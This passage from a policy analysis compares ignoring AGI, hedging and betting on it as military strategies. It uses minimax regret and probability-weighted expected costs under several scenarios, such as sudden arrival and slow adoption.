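| AGI does a fifth of the harm, whenever it comes | 2 | 60 | 10 | Ignore |

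The second row represents the objection that AGI may arrive too suddenly for hedges to work, and it moves the hedge from first place to last. If the hedge prevents more than 20 percent of the early harm there, its largest regret stays below the bet's. In the third row, the harm is so great that even preventing 60 percent of it doesn't keep the hedge's largest regret below the bet's. People who fear a decisive weapon have something like this in mind, but the row also assumes that the bet prevents all of the harm. A large bet can instead go to the wrong method, as happened with Strategic Computing.

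The last row shows the sceptics' case, in which militaries adopt AGI so slowly that it does little harm to anyone. Even a cheap hedge then costs more than it saves. It is reasonable that this assumption lowers the harm in two columns, since slow adoption would reduce harm at either date.

Judging options by their largest regret is cautious, because it gives an unlikely outcome as much weight as a likely one. A ministry that trusts its forecasts can instead weight each cost by its probability. With chances of 5, 25 and 70 percent, roughly what the later forecasts imply, the expected costs are 15 for ignoring AGI, 14.5 for the hedge and 56 for the bet. Hedging is then only slightly better than ignoring AGI, and it would be worse if the hedge cost 11. On these numbers, a ministry that relies on the later forecasts should hedge only where it can do so cheaply.

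A ministry can find out more about some of these numbers than others. It could have a skilled team attack its isolated networks without warning, using the best model available, and measure how much of the force still works the next day, but no exercise will show whether AGI arrives in 2030.
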